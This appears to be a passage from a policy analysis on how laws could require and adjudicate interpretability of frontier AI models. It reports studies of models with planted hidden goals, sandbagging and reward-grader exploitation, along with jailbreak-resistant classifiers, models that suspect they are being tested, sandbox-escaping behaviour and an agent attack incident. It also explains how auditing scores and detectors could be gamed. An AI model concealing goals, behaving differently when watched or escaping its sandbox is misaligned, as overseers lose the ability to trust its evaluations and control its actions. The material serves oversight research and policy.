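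A company could run thousands of analyses with different settings and file the most reassuring one. A rule could fix the settings in advance, but when Mahale fixed the most influential setting, the statements still differed 59.4 per cent of the time. If the law fixed every setting, all analysts would get the same answer, but only because the law had ruled out the alternatives.

Mahale proposes that the company list every analysis a competent person could defend and report how many of them agree. The regulator would then not need to decide which analysis is correct. At his most lenient setting, a regulator would accept an explanation only if 80 per cent of the analyses gave the same statement, and none of his explanations met that threshold. The company would still have a reason to keep the list short, so the regulator would need the power to add to it.

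Some of the scores are also easy to manipulate. Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything else to see whether the behaviour survives, or by switching off the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can inflate two scores of this kind without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

### Finding planted defects

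Auditing games avoid the question of which explanation is true, because the organisers know what the auditors are supposed to find. In Anthropic's 2025 game on hidden objectives, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that grade models' answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model with a hidden goal of this kind. The model had learned, for example, that some graders favoured answers that followed a poem with an extra verse about the poem. The researchers found features related to the graders' biases, and suppressing those features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. This is close to what a drafter would hope for, since the researchers identified a concealed trait inside the model and confirmed that it affected behaviour.

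But four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and they can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat the game many times. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, and chose 14 defects, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each defect in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and combined each way with both a milder and a stronger form of training against confessing the defect, which produced 56 models.

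The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In most versions of the experiment, it also had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the defect. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools did not look inside the model at all. They used another AI system to write many varied prompts, for instance fragments of text for the model to continue, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped only with some models:

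| How researchers planted the defect | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. The agent found one defect, a bias against AI regulation, in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with one of the models. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompt-writing tools each found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

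Looking inside models may still be useful despite these results. Haiku was a small model, and the agent often failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent asked only general coding questions. A better auditor might have done more with the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

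The results create a problem for anyone drafting an interpretability requirement. If a rule requires a certain detection rate, developers may find it easiest to meet with behavioural methods, but if it requires internal methods, auditors may have to use worse tools. A drafter who mainly wants to find dangerous traits should probably let auditors use whatever methods work.

A developer could also more than double its score without a better method, by building easier test models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 defects.

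An auditor could also game AuditBench's scoring. The benchmark allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so an auditor who had read the public list of 14 defects could name ten at random and be right 71 per cent of the time, better than the best tool. This hardly matters for comparing tools, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues designed the benchmark to do. But a legal test would need new, secret defects, some models with no planted defect, and a penalty for false alarms.

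### Why planted defects may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a defect by briefly training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that such training changes only a small, readable part of the model's internal patterns. A defect that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread much more widely through the network.

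The extra training can also leave traces of the training material. One AuditBench model gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the defect. Similarly, asking models to continue fragments of text succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned their defects from documents. A naturally occurring defect would not have been learned from such documents.

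Auditors in a game also have the advantage of knowing that there is something to find and that it is probably simple enough to describe in a sentence. A real defect might be a combination of tendencies that nobody has named.

Test models could also be harder to audit than models with natural defects, because researchers train them to hide the defect, whereas a natural defect might be obvious to anyone who looked. Nobody knows which kind of test model is most like a future frontier model with a real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many different kinds.

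The uncertainty matters most when auditors find nothing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models contain a hidden goal, and that auditors never raise false alarms. If auditors find 58 per cent of hidden goals, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has one from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent. If they find only 22 per cent of natural ones, it lowers the chance to about 16 per cent. A developer could report the 58 per cent rate, measured honestly on planted defects, when the 22 per cent rate applied to its own model. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a failure to find problems with their own methods would provide only very modest evidence of safety.

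### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The public mostly cares about what a model will do, so a regulator might ask the developer to predict its behaviour in new conditions and count the correct predictions. The raw count can be misleading. If a model refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 98 per cent of the time. A better score compares the developer with this simple guess:

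(accuracy − accuracy of the simple guess) / (1 − accuracy of the simple guess).

A developer that was right 99 per cent of the time would score (0.99 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0.5, meaning its explanation had eliminated half of the simple guess's errors.

The DeepMind experiment tested a narrower kind of prediction, whether a classifier that recognises harmful requests still works when the requests take an unfamiliar form. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks they had kept out of training. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful sentence into capital letters.

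The researchers compared two ways of reading the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models. The first, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples and adds up the results, but people can't tell from its thousands of numbers what it has detected. The second used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder, each of which a person could at least try to interpret. The researchers expected the second method to work better on new prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

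Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 on a measure of how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A single autoencoder feature could not separate the two kinds of prompt even in the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considered them useful for some purposes.

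One of those purposes was finding mistakes in the experiment. The researchers used the features to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probe as well. A prediction score would not reflect the autoencoder's role in finding the mistake. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect such mistakes.

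A high prediction score is therefore useful, but it is not evidence of understanding. In this experiment, the method that was harder to explain gave better predictions, so a developer trying to pass a test based on prediction would choose it.

The regulator would also need conditions that are new. If it published them, developers could train on them, and if developers chose their own, they could choose easy ones. A secret set would solve both problems for a while, but the regulator would have to replace it as its contents became known.

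Even a secret test loses value if the model recognises it as a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 situations where most problems could be solved only by escaping a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used forbidden credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world.

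The improvement may be real, but counting escapes cannot show how much of it depends on the model suspecting a test. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model did not always reveal in writing that it was aware of being tested. If researchers can find the internal pattern associated with that awareness, they can suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. A prediction that still held after this check would deserve more weight.

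### What an explanation lets someone prove

A mathematical proof could cover every input of a certain kind, including untested ones. Checking inputs one at a time is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. A proof would have to use the network's structure to deal with vast numbers of prompts together, and a good explanation might supply that structure. The regulator could then measure how much of the model's behaviour the proof covered.

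A valid proof would be stronger evidence than any of the other measures, but only about the exact statement it proved, and developers could choose an easy one. For example, a company could add a filter that deletes a particular word, then prove that its model's users will never see that word. The proof would be sound even if the company knew nothing about the network. Nobody knows how to write a requirement like "does not deceive its users" with the same precision.

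Current explanations are also too incomplete to support proofs about frontier models. Lindsey and colleagues built a readable replacement for a model, but a proof about the replacement would not automatically apply to the original, because the two differ in ways the researchers cannot interpret. Lindsey and colleagues called the gaps in their understanding "still unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are safe. Méloux and colleagues add that some questions about networks are so hard to answer computationally that explanations may face fundamental limits. They could check every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but had to restrict the search in a slightly larger one.

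### Training and selecting against a measure

All of these measures become less reliable when developers use them to decide which models to keep or how to train them. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models contain a hidden goal. Auditors find 58 per cent of the goals, and the developer discards those models. This is worthwhile because fewer of the remaining models are dangerous, but the auditors have already missed every hidden goal that remains. If their method tends to miss the same models each time, running it again will find almost nothing, far less than the original 58 per cent, even though nearly one remaining model in ten still has a hidden goal.

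Training a model against a detector for hidden goals can do more damage. The training may remove the hidden goal or only make the detector miss it, and the detector's output can't show which has happened. Training against graders that read a model's reasoning has the same problem.

AuditBench suggests that training a model against one auditing method can make other methods less reliable too. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess when questioned, but did not train them to defeat tools that read activations. Yet with the stronger form of this training, the auditing agent did worse on average when it had an internal tool than when it could only chat. The experiment does not fully isolate the cause, since an agent may also waste time on a misleading tool, but a regulator should not assume that an internal method stays reliable just because developers never trained against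 it.

A precise rule could reduce the problem by requiring developers to let independent auditors keep at least one detection method secret, and by forbidding developers to use its results in training. This resembles OpenAI's rule that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. The ban would be harder to apply to selecting among model versions, because a developer that learns its model has failed will naturally try another. Auditors could at least record how many versions they examined before one passed.

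### Which measures a drafter could use now

Developers already use interpretability as one of several sources of evidence. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" three internal methods as practical tools to investigate the model's behaviour. In the June card for Mythos 5, it reported internal analyses indicating that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. For Mythos 5.2, it combined interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states its overall conclusion about catastrophic harm from misalignment in one word, "low".

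That kind of judgement leaves outsiders unsure what would have changed it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic collects a lot of data about dangerous capabilities and then decides by "vibes", without saying what higher number would have crossed a threshold, though he thinks the decisions are usually good. Setting a number in advance would answer his complaint, but most of the available metrics for understanding, unlike those for some capabilities, measure the wrong thing.

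| What the regulator would count | Verdict | What the drafter should know |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that extracted features reconstruct | Fit for neither | Developers can report it as a warning about what an explanation leaves out. |
| Effects of changing the named parts | Evidence under a standard | An outsider should choose the behaviours, and the developer should report how many reasonable analyses agree. |
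| Planted defects that auditors find | Evidence under a standard | A rule can already require the game and publication of the results, including false alarms. |
| Predictions in new conditions | Fit for a rule now for a narrow classifier; otherwise evidence under a standard | The test prompts must be secret, and the score must show an improvement over a simple guess. |
| Guarantees derived from an explanation | Fit for neither in the case of frontier models | Developers could prove statements that are true but unimportant. |

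The auditing game comes closest to measuring something a legislature wants. Legislatures may eventually be able to set a pass mark for it if enough independent teams build varied test models. Until then, publishing the results without a pass mark would show regulators what good auditors can achieve and would not reward developers for building easy tests.

The narrow exception for classifiers could become law sooner. A regulator could require any classifier that screens for biological weapons requests to detect a fixed share of them, including requests disguised by jailbreaks it has never encountered, while wrongly flagging no more than a fixed share of harmless requests. The regulator would have to set both numbers by testing frontier models, since the DeepMind result comes from a much smaller model. This would be a useful safety rule, but it would not be an interpretability requirement,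 because a linear probe could satisfy it.

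## Who decides whether the requirement is met

As long as legislatures cannot justify a fixed threshold for how well a model must be understood, someone has to judge whether the evidence about each model is sufficient. The law could assign this decision to the developer, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. An ideal adjudicator would have access to the model, the skill to evaluate what researchers found inside it, no stake in the decision, and the power to act if the evidence falls short. No existing institution combines all four. Developers know their models best but want to release them. Independent judges would need help with even basic technical concepts, such as what an activation is.

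### The developer as judge

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own management makes the decision. Company specialists draft a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

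After approving a report, the two send it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must do so if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar dangers and its own add little.

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a pattern in a new model that might be a disposition to deceive, using a method that misses four in ten planted defects. The chief executive and the officer would decide whether the rest of the evidence makes up for this. The officer would also decide whether the work counts as the "meaningful" use of interpretability that the company has planned.

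There are good reasons to let a developer make such decisions, since it has complete access to the model, employs people who understand the methods, and can stop a release within hours. Anthropic also has some internal checks. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the officer must also go to a board member. These channels work best for breaches of procedure. An employee who thought the chief executive had accepted a weak safety argument would have trouble calling it a breach, because the policy authorizes the chief executive and the officer to decide whether the argument is adequate.

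In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer then in its policy. It concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it changed both requirements in the next version. The disclosure is to its credit, and the three-day delay probably did no harm, but Anthropic itself identified the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewrote the requirements. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

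### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if a reader could not meaningfully assess whether the company's conclusions are right. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions go that far.

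Even if a model showed signs of a hidden goal and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, outside review would therefore be compulsory only if the company also concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for automating research.

That conclusion can be a close call. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The current version depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private accounts of this from August. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that it had plausibly exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, read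 the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A factor of two alone would not meet the threshold. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Even so, the episode shows that an outsider with access to the unredacted numbers can contribute by describing them differently, as METR did, without having to prove Anthropic wrong.

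When Anthropic commissions a compulsory review, its rules on independence are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. The reviewers assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic may not restrict what they publish, except for confidential information.

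The weakness is the timing. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have approved the report before the reviewers comment. Reports also come out every three to six months rather than with each new model, so the public may already be using a model when the reviewers first read about it. Their criticism could embarrass the company, but they cannot delay a release.

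The Long-Term Benefit Trust can partly make up for the narrow conditions. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. The trust could use these powers to have an interpretability expert examine a model that falls well short of automating research. But the review may be private, and the trust cannot veto an ordinary report.

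About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could establish that the chief executive received his colleagues' criticisms before approving a report. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not judge whether those criticisms should have persuaded him.

### Evaluators inside the companies

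In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted such access. They had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. The risk also depends on things that testing the model does not reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

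On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

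Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. The team may tell the public whether they think a removal was justified.

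METR's terms are unusual even at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A law that used the phrase "independent evaluator" without defining it would therefore let a developer comply with the weakest version.

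OpenAI has made separate agreements with the four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms differ considerably:

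| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Employees may speak as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, with some exceptions | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; assessors must involve the company before talking in substance to anyone else | OpenAI approves which researchers they can consult |
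| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce will give its complete findings, which the public cannot read, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and say which requests OpenAI refused. Such a list is easy to produce and very useful, because it lets readers tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was not allowed to look.

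Critics think OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that outsiders often learn from employees what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It has also agreed in principle to procedures for resolving disputes.

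Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could keep evaluators from learning what those employees know.

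The main question for an interpretability requirement is who gets to study the models' internals. At OpenAI, that is mainly Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's job under this arrangement is to help the developer rather than judge it, though its research may be excellent.

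Anthropic employees are not allowed to share with METR certain details of the models' architecture, meaning how their parts are arranged. This probably makes little difference to someone reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, but an interpretability researcher checking a claim about what happens between two layers might need those details.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor can have excellent access and still depend on the company it audits. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business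 with the company they review. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. Accenture's position would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule, though it is unclear whether Anthropic intends Accenture to review those reports.

Nonprofits avoid some of this difficulty. Transluce, for example, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But a nonprofit still needs access, which the developer can decline to renew, so it could feel pressure even if it isn't paid. An evaluator that has spent a year learning how one company's models and tools work might lose the next year's access after a harsh report, and most of what it has learned would then be of little use.

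Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but METR's evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank cannot choose them or ask them to leave.

State lawmakers have begun to address outside auditing, through SB 315 in Illinois and two California bills introduced in 2025. As introduced, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier, so much would have depended on how often the attorney general withdrew approval. The other California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would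 also have collected reports of misconduct. Enrolment could help to expose dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors access to what they need to inspect.

A legislature could break the link between auditor and client more directly by charging every covered developer a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees, and letting the regulator assign them. Each developer would then have to give the assigned auditor access. But the regulator might assign people who know little about the developer's models, and the field has so few experts that excluding everyone with ties to a developer could leave almost nobody to do the audits.

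Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of dated safety goals, commits the company to publish a plan by 15 December 2026 for how governments could support evaluators, including who should pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic has more experience of embedding evaluators than most, but it also has a stake in what a law would require.

### A regulator that can demand access

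Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can require documents and information from a developer. If these don't establish whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

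The Commission can require a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in Europe or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's decision on a fine is not final, because the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but it does not require any developer to understand a model's internals. Because "state of the art" is an open standard, the Commission could argue that it covers interpretability methods if they became a normal part of good evaluation, much as the American consumer finance regulator read a decades-old credit statute as applying to complex algorithms. That argument would be weak now,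 because experts still disagree about which interpretability methods work.

An official with the legal power to obtain a model's activations would still need someone to interpret them. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientific experts, who can alert the Commission to risks and help with evaluations. However, developers and evaluators recruit from the same small pool of experts, and the Commission has to find ones without conflicts of interest.

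A regulator is also only partly independent. It does not profit from a launch, but it answers to politicians who may want a domestic company to succeed or a disfavoured one to fail. An official can misuse discretion to approve a release or to block one, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained about releases blocked on unspecified criteria. Publishing reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to a court would make such misuse harder.

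### Holding a company to its own text

California's SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The statute lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but the developer decides what the framework says about them. If the developer fails to follow its own framework, the state attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

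Under this unusual division of power, the company decides what its duty is, the attorney general decides whether to sue, and a judge decides whether the company kept its word. The judge doesn't need to know what good interpretability work looks like to find that a company promised an analysis and never did it.

The arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company commits in its framework to have auditors search each new model for hidden goals and to publish how often their method finds planted defects. Another commits only to "consider interpretability evidence where appropriate". If both skip the work for a new model, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that the evidence was not appropriate. The company that promised more faces the greater legal risk, so voluntary promises about understanding models could become vaguer once courts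 can enforce them.

SB 53 limits this somewhat. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still weaken the framework, but the public can see which promises it removed. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that exaggerated how well it understood a model might break this rule even if its framework promised nothing about interpretability.

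The penalty is also small for the companies concerned. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the $1 million maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent in Europe. A developer facing an expensive delay might find paying the penalty cheaper, although several violations could add up and companies care about their reputations.

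In the RSP, Anthropic says that it will address duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists alongside the RSP. The separation is sensible because statutes define "catastrophic risk" in particular ways, and the company wants its own policy to use the term in its plain meaning. But as a result, breaking a promise in the RSP does not automatically break the framework that California can enforce. Readers have to check which document contains a promise about interpretability to know whether it is legally binding.

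Courts are well placed to judge whether a company kept a definite promise, but they usually act late. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if he proves this, the judgment will come long after the incidents. A court can order parties to hand over evidence that an invited auditor would never see, and it can appoint an expert, as the Austrian court did in CK's case. These powers help investigate an accident, but they do little for a regulator that must decide about a release next month.

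### Fitting the adjudicator to the wording

No adjudicator is best for every kind of clause.

| Who decides | Access | Skill with model internals | Independence | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | It can stop the release, if it chooses to |
| Invited auditor | Whatever the developer allows | High in a few organisations | Depends on who pays and who controls access | It can publish criticism |
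| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Low, unless it hires or appoints experts | Independent of the company, but not of politics | It can order changes, and in Europe it can fine the developer or have a model withdrawn |
| Court | Evidence that it can order the parties to produce | Depends on expert witnesses | High | It can impose penalties, usually long afterwards |

Whoever decides what counts as "sufficient understanding" comes close to writing the law. If the developer decides, the clause requires only what the developer was already willing to do. A vague clause therefore needs an adjudicator that the developer did not choose, does not pay and cannot dismiss. The adjudicator must also publish its reasons so that others can learn what the clause means.

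A precise clause leaves much less to decide. If the law requires auditors to find eight of ten planted defects, someone has to check that the auditors did not know the defects in advance, that the test models were the right ones, and that the count is correct. A competent auditor could do this even if the developer paid, provided that a regulator sometimes repeated the test. Independence matters less because there is less room for biased judgement. The checker does need to be highly skilled, since an inexperienced one might not notice that the planted defects were unusually easy to find.

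The same distinction explains why Anthropic's annual review can work reasonably well within its limits. A reviewer needs little independence from the company to check whether it published a report on time, but would need a lot to judge whether its safety argument was strong.

A drafter can also divide a vague question into narrower ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's particular safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. Each claim is still difficult to assess, but evaluators can gather evidence about it without deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The regulator can then make that decision using the evaluators' findings.

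The method lets a developer choose the claims, so it could offer several that it knows to be true and omit the one that worries it. If a statute adopted this approach, the regulator should choose the claims, or at least be able to add to them, and should have to respond publicly when evaluators refute one. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

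### Whether outsiders can judge the evidence

Developers can object that there are too few qualified outsiders to judge the evidence. Few people can assess a claim about a frontier model's internals, and many of them work for the companies that make the models. An independent adjudicator who doesn't understand the evidence might approve a bad argument that looks impressive or reject a good one because it seems strange.

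The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives this objection some force. The investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent only six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators were skilled, and they were studying mainly what the agents under investigation had written and done. Studying the models' internals would probably have been harder.

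But having only six days on site is largely a problem of access and time, which a law can change. Regulators could give evaluators months with a model, as OpenAI has now given Apollo. They could also use systems like the National Deep Inference Fabric, which let outsiders run their own analyses without copying the weights. Access also builds skill, because researchers who can't study frontier models have little chance to become good at it. Since AI companies decide who gets that access, the argument that outside judges are too inexperienced is weaker when the companies make it.

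An outsider who cannot build a tool for finding hidden goals may still be able to ask how often it found planted ones, who planted them, how many false alarms it raised and which version of the model the researchers examined. These questions would not catch every subtle mistake in an analysis of activations, but they would expose a report that claimed much more than its method could support. METR, for example, could correct the impression left by "not yet by a factor of 2" mostly because it had seen the unredacted figures.

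The problem is harder when the only people able to check a result have worked on it or hope to work for the company. The regulator could have two teams with different interests examine the same evidence, one of them perhaps from a competing developer, and publish where they disagree. A competitor has a reason to look for faults, but the company would resist because a competitor also has a reason to want its secrets. Requiring evaluators to wait before taking jobs at companies they have assessed would also help, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career.

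If nobody outside the company can tell whether an interpretability result is sound, the regulator should give it no weight. The developer could still rely on limits to the model's access, monitoring, or behavioural tests that outsiders can repeat. This would put the burden of unreadable evidence on the developer, who is best able to make it readable, and would give developers a reason to train outside experts and share their tools.

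## What happened to voluntary commitments

AI developers have been publishing their own safety promises since 2023, and enough of these have reached their deadlines or changed to compare how different wordings held up. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published the first such framework and logs its changes in unusual detail. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its goals, so its record is better evidence about wording than about the safety of its models.

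### The retired interpretability goal

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", due on 1 October 2026. The constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The full text of the goal is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed.

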